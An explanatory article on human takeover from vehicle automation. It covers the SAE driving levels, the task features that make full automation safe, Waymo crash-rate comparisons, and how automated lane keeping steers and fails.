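# When full automation of a task is safe, and how people take back control when conditions change

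## Who controls, who watches and who takes over

Automation is the use of machines to do work that people would otherwise do. Some automated systems run unattended. Many others work only part of the time, or only in certain conditions, and need a person who can take over when those conditions end. Researchers have studied how people take over from automation in aircraft and undersea vehicles and, in recent years, mainly in cars.

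A driver on a motorway might switch on a lane-keeping system of the kind that United Nations Regulation No. 157 covers. The system steers, holds the speed and keeps its distance from the lorry ahead. The driver does not have to watch the road and is reading on the central screen. The car then reaches roadworks where the contractor has removed the old white lines and the temporary ones have not started yet, so the cameras lose the lane. The driver hears a warning and sees a message to take over. She looks up, finds cones where she expected a lane, works out which way the traffic is going and takes the wheel.

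The whole event is called a *handback*. The system's request is a *transition demand*, and the driver's part, from noticing the need to take over to having the car under stable control, is the *takeover*. Nothing in the car had broken and the system worked as designed, but safety still depended on someone who a moment earlier had no reason to be looking.

### Stages and degrees

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits a task into four stages that designers can automate separately: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A radar that measures the gap to the car in front automates the gathering. If a computer turns that measurement into a collision warning, the analysis is automatic too, but the driver still decides whether to brake and does the braking. Adaptive cruise control, which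 slows the car by itself to keep the gap, automates all four stages for speed and none for steering. *To automate or not to automate* (Young and Stanton, 2023) points out that the same sensors could equally be used to advise the driver about speed and distance, leaving the driver to work the pedals.

Automation also comes in degrees. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remote-controlled underwater vehicles and their manipulator arms, set out a scale of these degrees that became the model for many later ones. At the bottom, the operator does everything. Further up, the computer lists options, then recommends one, then carries it out if the operator approves. Higher still, it announces what it is about to do in time for the operator to stop it. At the top, it does the whole job and decides whether to tell the operator. The important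 step for handbacks is in the middle of the scale, between "acts if the operator approves" and "acts unless the operator objects". An inattentive operator only delays a system that needs approval, but lets an error through when the system acts unless stopped.

These stages and degrees are best treated as a vocabulary for describing automation, because it is less clear how much they predict. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports an experiment that varied which parts of a dynamic control task the computer performed. When person and computer drew up the options jointly, performance was significantly worse than when either did it alone. When the computer picked among the options, operators had a lighter workload and a better grasp of the situation, but overall performance improved only slightly. More automation was therefore not uniformly better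 or worse, though this was a single laboratory task. Jamieson and Skraaning, in an exchange with David Kaber, agree with him that models built on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and they complain of a "frustrating discrepancy" between prediction and observation. Young and Stanton add that such scales are largely descriptive and give no reason for assigning a given task to the person or the machine.

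### One test for the SAE levels

SAE International, an engineering body, maintains a separate scale for cars as standard J3016. The current edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), runs from Level 0 (no driving automation) to Level 5 (automated driving in all conditions in which people can drive). The levels cover the moment-to-moment work of driving (steering, controlling speed, watching the road and reacting to it), but not the choice of where to go. Most of the difficulty is in Levels 2, 3 and 4, which differ in who must notice when something starts to go wrong and who must respond.

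| Level | Who must notice | Who must respond |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The driver, who watches the road throughout | The driver |
| 3 | The system, which then alerts the driver | The driver |
| 4 | The system | The system |

Level 2 and Level 3 can look the same to a passenger, because in both the car steers and controls its own speed, but they differ in the driver's duty to watch. In its chart for the public, SAE International (2021) tells the Level 2 driver to supervise constantly, and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation says this driver must be ready to take control "with or without warning". SAE tells the Level 3 driver, "When the feature requests, you must drive", and gives no such instruction for Level 4.

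The table simplifies Level 3 in one respect. In the 2026 edition, the person takes over driving after an alert *or an evident vehicle malfunction*. Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation* reproduces a list of roles that also expects the user to react to vehicle failures as well as requests. If a tyre bursts, the driver cannot wait for a message, so she may read but has to stay awake and able to feel that something is wrong with the car.

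A system's level of automation depends on whether safety requires someone to respond to its alerts, not on whether it issues them. Butcher (2021) reported in *SAE refines AD and ADAS level definitions* that the standard's revision that year made this clearer: a Level 3 system may perform some of the emergency response itself, and a Level 4 system may issue some alerts.

J3016 treats driving and fallback as separate abilities. In an earlier edition, SAE International (2016) defined "fallback" as the response to a relevant failure, or to leaving the conditions the system was designed for. A person or the system must then either carry on driving or bring the vehicle to a condition of minimal risk. The standard notes that a system able to drive may not be able to do this, and gives the example of a Level 3 car that comes upon a crash and asks the user to take over.

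These conditions make up the *operational design domain*. J3016, whose wording ANSI (2018), the American standards institute, reproduces, describes them as the specific conditions for which the makers designed a given system or feature. They include the type of road, the range of speeds, the weather and the light. A Level 4 shuttle confined to a few streets has a small domain, but within it the shuttle counts as *full automation* because the machine performs the whole task, including the response to its own failures, and nobody needs to stand by. Level 2 and 3 systems are *partial automation*, however wide their domains and however well they drive.

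The limits of a domain can be hard to anticipate, even when they are easy to specify. Merat and Louw (2020), in *Allocation of Function to Humans and Automation and the Transfer of Control*, observe that many of the present limits come from shortcomings in road infrastructure and can appear suddenly and unexpectedly. They contrast the road with the factory floor, where designers first divided work between people and machines. There a worker can start and stop the task, and a late transfer of control does no damage. Engineers use the term *safe state* for a condition in which a machine can remain unattended without serious danger. A factory machine reaches its safe state by switching off. A car's safe state is standing still off the carriageway, but the car has to drive there, and switching off in the middle lane at motorway speed would leave nobody steering.

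### In and out of the loop

J3016 assigns roles based on a system's design, regardless of what people do. Under the standard, someone who stops watching the road while cruise control is on is still the driver but is neglecting that role. This works for a standard but is less suited to studying handbacks, because a takeover starts from whatever the person was doing.

*Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving* (Lu, Happee and colleagues, 2016) fills this gap with a model of actual behaviour. The model has a pair of switches for steering, one for the driver and one for the automation, and another pair for speed. A separate quantity, alpha, represents how closely the driver is monitoring the road, from 0 (for example, asleep) to 1 (fully aware). When only one switch in each pair is on at a time, the driver and automation take turns, as in the roadworks handback. This is *traded control*.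 They have *shared control* when both switches in a pair are on, as when a lane-keeping aid presses gently on the steering wheel while the driver holds it. Each party's input then carries a weight that can change from moment to moment.

Three drivers might sit in identical cars while the automation steers and manages the speed. One watches the road continuously, one looks up now and then, and one is asleep. Lu and colleagues count these as three different driving states, but under J3016 all three cars are at the same level.

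Monitoring gives the driver *situation awareness*. Lu and colleagues rely on the 1995 definition by the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, in which situation awareness means perceiving what matters in a situation, understanding it, and anticipating what comes next. At the roadworks, the driver has to see the cones, understand that her lane is closing, and expect the lorry beside her to hold its course. A single number such as alpha doesn't separate these three parts, even though a driver can look straight at the cones and still not have worked out where the lorry will go.

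A person is *out of the loop* when they are neither controlling a task nor following it closely enough to take control immediately. The condition is much older than automated cars. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing class of jobs, created by automation, in which operators have very high responsibility and very little to do. In the same year, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation leaves operators responsible for taking over while weakening their ability to do so.

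Responsibility and authority have to change hands along with the steering wheel. Merat and Louw, drawing on earlier work by Frank Flemisch and colleagues, distinguish responsibility (who is accountable for the task) from authority (who may take it or assign it), and problems can arise with either one separately. They leave open whether a system that is working properly should give up control to an impaired driver who asks for it. But they suggest that a person should have less authority to take control the longer the system has been running, because attention, awareness and skill fade in the meantime. This is hard to reconcile with Level 3 automation, in which a car may drive for an hour and then require the driver to take back all of the authority when conditions are difficult.

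### How a handback begins

In the roadworks example, the system detected its limit while it could still drive, and it prompted the person to take over in good time. Level 3 assumes this kind of handback, which is the most favourable kind because the car keeps driving while the person gets ready.

A system can also stop controlling the car suddenly, because a sensor fails or the road changes faster than the software can handle. The alarm sounds only as the system stops. The driver at least knows that she is needed, but nobody is driving while she works out what is happening.

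The system can also make an error without detecting it. Suppose the contractor's scraping left a faint trace of the old white line, and the cameras lock on to it. The car then steers towards the cones as smoothly as before. Every indicator shows normal operation and no alarm sounds, so the only evidence of trouble is outside the windscreen.

Lu and colleagues sort transitions by whether they are required, who starts them and who is in control afterwards. On that scheme a timely request and a sudden collapse are the same type, "automation-initiated, driver in control", although the time available to the driver could hardly differ more. The undetected error belongs elsewhere, as a mandatory transition that the driver has to start. (She may also take over simply because she would like to drive, which is optional and raises few of these difficulties.)

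Merat and Louw describe a driving-simulator experiment on what they call silent failures, in which the automation failed without first giving a take-over warning. They mention missing or obstructed lane markings as a possible real-world cause. Each participant drove twice. In the drive representing Level 2, they read words on message signs above the road, which kept their eyes up. The drive representing Level 3 added a visual search task on a screen near the gear lever. After the failure, drivers with the extra task took longer to regain control, left their lane significantly more often and moved their eyes more erratically. Merat and Louw take the eye movements as a sign that the drivers were trying to gather information from the road and the dashboard display at once.

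The result is evidence about distraction more than about the levels themselves, since the automation failed in the same way in both drives and only the second task differed. It also shows a weakness of Level 3. At Level 2, the driver is responsible for catching errors the system misses, even if in practice she isn't watching. At Level 3, she is allowed to look away, so nobody is responsible for catching those errors. A Level 3 design therefore needs both a driver who can respond and a machine that reliably detects its own limits.

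Young and Stanton would rather avoid the arrangement. They think either the person or the automation should control a task, and that designers should hold automation back until it can take over completely. In their view, almost-reliable automation is the worst kind, because people come to depend on it and are then unprepared when it fails. They make an exception for narrow sub-tasks such as stability control, which J3016 does not count as driving automation. They also report the main objection to waiting, which is that automated vehicles only slightly safer than human drivers could, according to some models, save hundreds of thousands of lives over 15 to 30 years. They reply that the same sensors can be used to inform the driver in the meantime, and they doubt whether such estimates allow for the accidents that partial automation causes.

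Their standard for giving up human control is that the system can do the whole task in all situations. A Level 4 system meets a weaker standard, doing the whole task only inside a stated domain, and whether that is enough depends a good deal on the task. This raises two questions: when a task needs no human backup and, when it does need one, whether a person who has been out of the loop can provide it.

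## Task features that make full automation safe

The first attempts to decide which tasks to automate compared people with machines. Later attempts examined the task itself, which is more useful when nobody will be ready to step in.

### From strengths to uncertainty

In 1951 a committee of the US National Research Council, preparing for a national air traffic control system, listed what people do better and what machines do better. *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) reproduces the list, known to engineers as Fitts's list after the psychologist Paul Fitts. Machines are faster, stronger and more consistent. They can handle many channels at once, store information exactly and reason quickly from rules they already have, but they recover badly from errors. People are slower, but they sense a wider range of things, cope better with variation and noise, can work from particular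 cases to a general principle, and are good at correcting mistakes.

On a motorway, the list would assign hours of small steering corrections to the machine and unexpected roadworks to the person, a division that makes it necessary to hand control back. In a 2002 criticism that Cummings cites, Sidney Dekker and David Woods objected that such lists are used to find places where a machine can replace a person, and so give engineers a possibly mistaken justification for doing it. That justification depends on the rest of the job staying the same, but a driver who no longer steers has a different job. The list also only compares people with machines. A camera may read a half-covered road sign better than a person does and still not read it well enough to work alone.

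The paper in which Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided tasks into four stages also proposed criteria for choosing what to automate. A designer first asks how a given degree of automation would affect the person's workload, awareness and skill, then how reliable the automation is, how likely its errors are and how much harm they would do. By these criteria, a machine may make low-risk decisions by itself, and also decisions that a person would not have time to make. Most of the damage that automation does to human performance matters only if a person may have to step in. If nobody ever will, the case for automation depends on its reliability and the likely harm from its errors, so full automation can be easier to justify than nearly full automation.

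Cummings proposes uncertainty as the guide to which tasks can be safely automated. Her scheme starts from three kinds of behaviour that the engineer Jens Rasmussen described in 1983, which she illustrates with flying. Skill-based behaviour is trained and almost automatic, such as correcting a difference between the aircraft's actual and intended state. Rule-based behaviour means choosing and following a stored procedure, as when a pilot sees a warning light and consults the manual. Knowledge-based behaviour means forming a plan from an understanding of how things work. The captain of US Airways Flight 1549 had to do this in 2009, when the plane had lost its engines and he had to choose between a nearby airport and the Hudson River. Cummings adds a fourth kind, expertise, which people gain only by using their knowledge in widely varying conditions. A pilot who has dealt with many failures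 has more expertise than one who has flown the same hours without any.

Uncertainty increases as tasks move from skills to rules, knowledge and expertise, and the case for automation weakens. Skill-based tasks are the best candidates if the sensors are reliable. Rule-based tasks are possible candidates if the rules are well established and tested. The computer can organise and filter the data for tasks that need knowledge, but for those that need expertise, Cummings would have it assist a person, who reasons better than it does. The four kinds overlap, and a single event can involve several. On Flight 1549, the captain chose to land on the river, while the Airbus's computers calculated the ideal glide speed and held the right attitude for landing, an attitude that pilots find difficult to hold.

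Thomas Sheridan, who co-wrote the 1978 scale of automation, doubted in a 2000 essay that allocating tasks between people and machines could be a science. Cummings borrows from him the phrase "curse of dimensionality" to describe how each new variable multiplies the combinations a designer must consider. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 combinations, and thirty give more than a billion. Cummings concludes that no equation will ever determine the allocation, which is "as much art as science". An engineer can still examine a task for features that make a machine's errors rarer or less harmful.

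### What the machine can measure

Low uncertainty matters because engineers choose a machine's responses, or the method for finding them, in advance. Driverless trucks in some mines have a very regular job, shuttling between pick-up and drop-off points. Cummings reports that they followed the same tracks so exactly that they wore ruts, and engineers had to program some variation into their driving. Route planning also follows clear rules but suits a machine less well. The planner finds the quickest route based on the data it has, but a crash or a storm can make that route slow or impassable.

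A regular task can still be unsafe to automate if the machine lacks complete and reliable information about it. An autopilot uses accelerometers, gyroscopes, satellite navigation and engine sensors, which measure the aircraft's state more precisely than a pilot can. Surgical robots had nothing comparable when Cummings wrote, so surgeons guided the instruments remotely. Good sensors can also fail. On Air France Flight 447, in 2009, icing corrupted the airspeed readings, and the crew could not cope with the resulting uncertainty. Poor light limits some robotaxis (driverless taxis) today. According to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026), Tesla has moved the end of its robotaxi service in Austin only from 10 p.m. to 11 p.m., and its chief executive, Elon Musk, explained that pets are hard to see at night.

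Testing is informative about the tested situations and others much like them, so it helps if designers can list the situations the machine will meet. Chess has an enormous but finite number of positions, and nothing off the board affects the game. Outside such closed settings, planning software tends to be what Cummings calls brittle, because it accounts only for the variables its designers identified as important. A human driver can easily handle a police officer waving cars through a red light, but in 2014 Cummings considered this extremely difficult for a driverless car. Designers can add the officer to their list and may still miss similar cases, such as a builder directing traffic with a shovel.

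A machine also needs a goal that someone can state as a quantity. An autopilot's goal, for example, is to minimize the difference between the present heading and the chosen one. Cummings notes that in military command it is often unclear what the best solution would be, and an adequate answer found quickly may be better than an optimum calculated from wrong assumptions. In an experiment she reports, one operator controlled several robots in a search task, and results were up to 50% better when the operator could coach the highly automated system than when it worked by itself. City driving has a smaller version of the same difficulty. A car that waits until a turn carries no risk may never turn, and the highway code doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable to avoid a given delay.

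### What happens after an error

Small errors stay small if the machine detects them quickly. A car that parks itself continuously measures the gap to the kerb and can adjust the steering before a tyre touches it. Errors in treating high blood pressure are harder to detect quickly, because a new drug may take weeks to show its effect and a change of diet can have a similar effect. Cummings describes Athena, a decision-support system that implements treatment guidelines for high blood pressure and for opioids. The computer searches and filters, and doctors guide it from their own experience.

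Detecting an error is of little use if the next action cannot correct it. A car that has drifted ten centimetres towards the lane marking can move back without harm, but a surgeon can't undo a cut, and a driver who has pulled out in front of a lorry may be unable to avoid a collision. The consequences of an error, which Parasuraman and colleagues made a criterion, therefore depend on how much time and room remain to correct it, as well as on how bad the worst outcome would be.

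When correction fails, the machine needs a safe state that it can reach in time. A lift can stop and hold its position, but an aircraft in flight has to keep flying until it lands. Moving to a safe state can also go wrong. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) describes a driverless Cruise car that hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. The car stopped after the impact and then tried to pull over to the side of the road. This would usually have been the right thing to do, but the pedestrian was underneath the car, which dragged them along.

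The last feature is a need to respond faster than a person can. Cummings estimates that people take about half a second to act on a decision, not counting the time to think. If the task allows less than that, a person cannot serve as a backup. Young and Stanton mention fast jets so complex that nobody could fly them without a computer. Speed does not justify automation when a person has enough time to respond, as the captain of Flight 1549 did with about three minutes. A fast response can also be wrong, as when automatic braking reacts in a tenth of a second to a shadow on the road.

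A task need not have all of these features, because some can make up for others. If stopping is always safe, the designers do not have to list every odd situation, because the machine can stop in any it does not recognise. If every error is small and correctable, the sensors can be a little noisy. However, a safe state does not help if the machine cannot detect that something is wrong.

### Three systems that work without a backup

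Electronic stability control, which helps keep a car from skidding, has most of the features that make full automation safe. Sensors measure the steering angle, the speed of each wheel and how fast the car is rotating. A computer compares the turn the driver is steering with the turn the car is making. If the two differ, it brakes individual wheels and may cut engine power until they match again. The system can measure how far it is from its goal, it gets feedback within milliseconds, and it can reverse each correction with the next. No driver could do this, because a car has one brake pedal for all four wheels. When the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) required the system in 2007, it estimated that stability control would cut single-vehicle crashes by 34% for ordinary cars and by 59% for sport utility vehicles.

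The system does this without any information about the road ahead. It cannot distinguish a bend from a cliff edge, and does not need to, because the driver still chooses where the car goes. If it detects a fault in itself, it can switch off and leave the driver with an ordinary car. Young and Stanton exempt it from their objection to partial automation because the sub-task needs little or no conscious thought from the driver.

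In a driverless metro, the machine does all the driving. Designers made the task suitable for full automation by changing the surroundings. Fences and tunnels keep other traffic out, many lines have doors along the platform edge, and the signalling system tracks every train. A train that meets something unexpected can stop, and the signals hold the trains behind it. But if there is a fire, it is usually better to continue to the next station than to stop in a smoke-filled tunnel. Driverless metros have carried passengers since the early 1980s.

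Accidents on driverless rail lines have been rare. In one of the worst, in Osaka in 1993, a train's brakes failed and it hit the buffers at a terminus, injuring about 200 people. The closed track could not prevent that failure. In Kuala Lumpur in 2021, by contrast, a staff member was driving an empty train by hand on a normally driverless system when it hit an automatic train, injuring more than 200 passengers. These two accidents do not give an accident rate, and comparing lines with and without drivers would require the number of journeys on each.

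Automatic ground-collision avoidance, which the US Air Force has used on F-16 fighters since 2014, goes furthest in taking control from a person. A pilot can lose consciousness in a hard turn as blood drains from the brain, or become disoriented and dive without realising it. The system continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the path meets the ground and the pilot hasn't corrected it by the last moment when recovery is possible, the computer rolls the wings level and pulls up hard. It returns control once the aircraft is climbing away from the ground.

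The ground-collision system works under unusually good conditions. Mountains do not move, the map is complete enough, and the goal (staying above the ground) is easy to measure. The system also waits until the last moment to act, which answers the main objection from pilots, who have to fly low on purpose and would switch off a system that kept interfering. The Air Force credits it with saving at least ten pilots. That count doesn't show how often the system has pulled up needlessly, but each rescue involved a pilot who was seconds from hitting the ground and was not recovering. Because the machine is the backup for the pilot, there is no human backup to lose focus during long stretches of inactivity, and the computer works as well after 300 idle hours as it did at the start.

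### Keeping a lane and turning left

The same features separate keeping a car in its lane on a motorway from turning across oncoming traffic at a city junction without a green arrow, although a driver may do both within ten minutes.

| Feature | Keeping a motorway lane | Turning left across city traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Low uncertainty | Traffic flows one way and mostly holds its course | Oncoming drivers, cyclists and pedestrians may each change their minds |
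| Complete information | Lane markings and the car ahead, while both are visible | A waiting van can hide the vehicle that matters |
| Situations one can list | Fairly few, until roadworks or debris appear | Very many, because road users combine freely |
| Measurable goal | Distance from the centre of the lane | A gap that is safe enough, without endless waiting |
| Quick feedback | Continuous | Poor, since a bad choice of gap shows only as the other car closes in |
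| Correctable errors | Small steering errors, yes | Partly, until the car is in the oncoming lane |
| Safe state in time | Difficult at speed in a middle lane | Easy before the turn begins, bad halfway through |
| Faster than a person | Useful when the car ahead brakes hard | Seldom needed to choose the gap, sometimes needed to abandon it |

Lane keeping does better than the left turn on nearly every row of the table. In Cummings's scheme it is a skill, and engineers were later able to write down a control law for it. The left turn requires judging what other people intend. A designer following the table would automate motorway driving first and city junctions last, as makers of private cars have largely done. Lane keeping is weak on one row, the safe state, which matters most once the driver stops watching.

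### The challenge from driverless taxis

Several companies have put driverless cars into city traffic. The largest service, Waymo, belongs to Google's parent company and began carrying the public without drivers in Phoenix in 2020. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

According to Waymo's figures, its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. Crashes involving a serious injury or a death were 95% lower, with about three where human drivers would have had about 58. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, while human drivers would have had about 404 over the same distance. This is the most relevant result for left turns. It includes every kind of collision at an intersection, whoever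 was at fault, so it does not isolate left turns, but so low a total would be hard to achieve with cars that turned left badly.

The two groups report crashes differently, which makes them harder to compare. Waymo takes its own crashes from the reports that NHTSA requires of companies with automated vehicles, and human drivers' crashes from police records in the same counties. It leaves out freeways and weights the human rate towards the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figure to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates are never reported to the police. Without that last adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%. Waymo makes no such adjustment for crashes in which an airbag opened, where the reduction is again 82%.

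*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) applied this peer-reviewed method to the first 56.7 million miles. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* gives the main results as 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, 92% fewer pedestrian crashes and 96% fewer crashes at intersections. The figures for 271 million miles are Waymo's own update. The similar reduction at intersections over nearly five times the distance is reassuring, although the larger total includes the earlier miles and Waymo staff worked on both analyses.

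Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, provide an outside check in a preprint that has not yet passed peer review. They read the narrative of each reported crash from July 2021 to December 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police about it. At least two of the three authors had to agree on the coding, and all three discussed disputed cases. They judged only 22% of the 736 crashes involving automated cars from all companies to be serious enough. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06 (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%).

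The gap between 68% and 82% arises partly because the studies count different crashes. Teoh and colleagues include crashes without injuries, and for injury crashes alone they find a reduction of 81%, almost the same as Waymo's. The human baselines differ far more. In San Francisco, Waymo uses 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Some of this difference comes from the allowance for unreported crashes, and much of the rest is probably geographic, because the Institute's figure averages over the whole urban area while Waymo's is weighted towards the busier districts that its cars serve. Even against the lower baseline, Waymo's injury crash rate in San Francisco was about three-quarters lower (0.31 against 1.27). Waymo's cars therefore seem to have fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but the exact percentage for a single city depends heavily on the choice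 of human benchmark.

The evidence has gaps whichever baseline is right. Waymo says it hasn't yet driven far enough to compare deaths alone, and none of its cities gets much snow. Nearly half of its cars in the Institute's crash sample were empty, which leaves fewer people to injure, though this would not explain the fall in airbag deployments. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it is easier than matching a careful driver. Teoh and colleagues found no clear advantage in crashes with cyclists, but their sample had only three. Waymo's larger count has nine injury crashes with cyclists, where 65 would be expected.

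The results also come from only one company. Others do not publish the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate, and IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) warns that the present reporting system could not monitor a large expansion. Raw crash counts are not a substitute for rates. The Los Angeles Times found that Waymo's reported crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025, but the fleet was growing quickly and most of the crashes caused no apparent injuries.

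### Which features the taxis still need

Driverless taxis get some of the information they need before they set off. Quartz (2026) reports that, according to analysts, Waymo's cars travel only on urban roads that the company has already mapped. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) describes how human drivers map new cities first. The map reduces uncertainty by giving the car the positions of the kerb and the traffic lights before it arrives, so it can use its sensors mainly to track what moves. Remote staff can also advise a car that meets a confusing situation, but they do not stand by to intervene in an emergency.

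The taxis depend just as much on being able to stop. In the Institute's sample, almost half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a limit of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. On such streets, a car that cannot interpret a scene can slow down, wait or pull in, usually with no worse result than other drivers honking. But stopping has risks. The Los Angeles Times counted 82 crashes in which the car was standing still, out of 186 Waymo crashes in Los Angeles County so far in 2026. Rear-end collisions also show one of the smaller improvements in Waymo's own figures, with 88 injury crashes against about 169 expected. They make up about half of all its injury crashes. Because cars also wait at red lights, these numbers do not show that unnecessary stops cause the collisions, only that a stationary car in traffic still depends on the driver behind paying attention.

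The taxis suggest that full automation can be safe even when the world is unpredictable. Waymo says its cars, which drive millions of miles a week, regularly encounter events such as pedestrians stepping out from behind parked cars and other drivers running red lights. Its designers cannot have listed every combination of these events, so the company uses simulation, road testing and a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. In one simulation study, Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced a human driver with their software. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the one who had to respond. These are the developer's own simulations, so they are weaker evidence than the road record, but they show how a company can test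 situations too rare or too dangerous to wait for.

Cummings's scheme, which ranks tasks by the kind of thinking a person needs to do them, needs amending on this point. She was right that sensors were the obstacle in 2014, and she expected people to keep making judgements under uncertainty for some time. The record at junctions suggests that the thinking a person needs for a task is a poor guide to what a machine can learn. Uncertainty about what others will do is tolerable if the car can detect them in time, react faster than they do and give way whenever their intentions are unclear. Darkness, snow or a failed sensor can still create uncertainty about what is there at all, which remains as dangerous as before.

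Young and Stanton's "all situations" standard also looks stricter than the evidence requires. Cars that drive themselves only within a few mapped cities don't need a person ready to take the wheel, so they avoid the human weakness that worries Young and Stanton.

Traffic is more regular on motorways, but there is less evidence of how safely automated cars drive there. Waymo had driven only limited distances on motorways by mid-2026 and leaves them out of its comparison with human drivers. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025), written entirely by Waymo employees, provides separate human crash rates so that the company's motorway driving can be judged later. Finding somewhere safe to stop is harder than following the lane, because a car in moving motorway traffic covers about 30 metres every second and may have to cross several lanes to reach the shoulder.

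## How automated lane keeping is built and confined

Engineers have written software that follows a motorway lane, and regulators have made its task easier by limiting where and how fast it may drive. Regulators call this an *Automated Lane Keeping System* (ALKS). The version of Regulation No. 157 that took effect in January 2023 defines it as a system that, once the driver switches it on, keeps the vehicle in its lane at up to 130 km/h by controlling steering and speed for long periods without further input (UN, 2023).

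The software repeats a cycle many times a second. It detects the lane edges and other vehicles, estimates where the car is in the lane and which way it points, plans a path, steers along it and adjusts the speed.

### From painted lines to a steering angle

A camera behind the windscreen films the road, and image-recognition software identifies the pixels that show lane markings. The software then uses the camera's height and tilt to convert those pixels into positions on the road. This works well close to the car but poorly far away. If the camera has 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree view, a 15-centimetre-wide line 100 metres away spans less than three pixels. Small movements of the car add to the error. With the camera mounted 1.3 metres above the road, if braking dips the nose by a tenth of a degree and the software does not correct for it, a mark 100 metres away will be placed at about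 115 metres.

Radar is better at measuring the distance to other vehicles. It times the reflections of radio waves and uses the change in their frequency to measure how fast the gap is closing. Level 3 cars have usually added lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses and gives a more detailed outline of each object.

The software then fits a smooth curve to each edge of the lane and uses these curves to calculate how far the car is from the middle of the lane (the lateral error), the angle between the car and the lane (the heading error) and how sharply the lane bends (the curvature). Because single camera frames are noisy, the software also predicts these quantities from the car's speed and rate of turn. A Kalman filter, the usual tool for this, combines the prediction with the measurement, giving more weight to whichever has the smaller expected error. For example, if a car at 72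 km/h is 20 centimetres left of centre and angled 0.01 radians (about half a degree) to the left, it should be 21 centimetres from the centre a twentieth of a second later. If the camera then measures 27 centimetres and the filter gives that measurement a third of the weight, the new estimate is 23 centimetres.

The planned path normally runs down the middle of the lane, though the planner may shift it slightly to leave more room beside a lorry. A standard steering law then combines the bend in that path with a correction for each error:

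δ = Lκ − k₁e − k₂ψ

Here δ is the angle of the front wheels in radians, and L is the wheelbase, the distance in metres between the front and rear axles. The curvature κ is one divided by the radius of the bend. The lateral error e is in metres, and the heading error ψ is in radians. All of these except L are positive to the left. Engineers choose the gains k₁ and k₂ to set how strongly the car corrects each error.

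A car with a wheelbase of 3 metres is travelling through a left-hand bend with a radius of 500 metres, again at 72 km/h. It is 0.3 metres left of centre and points 0.01 radians too far left. The gains are 0.005 radians per metre for lateral error and 0.2 for heading error. The bend alone needs 3 ÷ 500 = 0.006 radians of left steering. Correcting the lateral error subtracts 0.005 × 0.3 = 0.0015 radians, and correcting the heading error subtracts 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002. That leaves 0.0025 radians, about a seventh of a degree. The car keeps turning left, but less tightly than the road does, so it moves back towards the lane's centre.

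If there is no tyre slip or steering delay, the car's offset from the lane centre first grows to 35 centimetres, because the car still points the wrong way, and then falls below 5 centimetres after about four seconds. The heading term keeps the car from weaving. With a lateral correction alone, the car would reach the centre while still pointing across it, swing over to the other side, and repeat. Engineers also have to reduce the gains as speed rises, because the same wheel angle produces about 4.7 times as much sideways acceleration at 130 km/h as at 60 km/h. Many controllers also include a term for tyre slip, which the simple law leaves out.

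To control speed, the software multiplies the car's speed by a chosen time gap, which gives a target distance to the vehicle in front. It then accelerates or brakes according to how far the real gap is from the target and how fast the gap is changing. Bends also limit speed, because sideways acceleration equals speed squared divided by radius. A car that stays below 3 metres per second squared (m/s²) can take a bend of 500-metre radius at 130 km/h but must slow to about 99 km/h for one of 250 metres.

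### Where the cycle breaks down

When paint wears away, the camera loses the far end of the line first, so it gives less warning of the next bend. If the line disappears, the software can continue for a while on prediction. A car 1.9 metres wide in a 3.75-metre lane has about 92 centimetres to spare on each side. At 108 km/h, an undetected heading error of half a degree takes the car across that gap in three and a half seconds, or a little over 100 metres. Prediction can therefore cover a short break in the paint, but not a long stretch of new, unmarked tarmac.

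Low sun can overload the camera so that paint and road look equally white. On a wet road, a sealed crack may shine more brightly than the real marking. A false line is more dangerous than a missing one because the software can detect that a line is missing but treats a false line as real.

Roadworks interfere with lane keeping at several steps. The old and new markings may both be visible, and any stored map shows the road as it was before the work began. The lanes are also narrower. A temporary lane of 2.7 metres leaves the same car 40 centimetres on each side, so the 35-centimetre offset in the steering example would put its wheels 5 centimetres from the line.

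In a sharp curve, the first term of the steering law is only as accurate as the curvature estimate. If the software estimates a bend's radius as 500 metres when it is actually 400, the steering angle will be too small. At 108 km/h, without correction, the car would drift 22 centimetres in the first second and a total of 90 centimetres after two seconds. The error terms correct the drift only after it has begun.

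Just as a system can detect a false lane line, its speed control can mistake a harmless object for an obstacle. Bridges and sign gantries reflect radar as stopped cars do, so many older cruise-control systems ignored stationary objects to avoid braking for harmless ones. An ALKS cannot do this, because track tests under the UN regulation require it to stop for a stationary car, motorcycle and pedestrian. It must also pass over a manhole lid or a small branch without braking hard.

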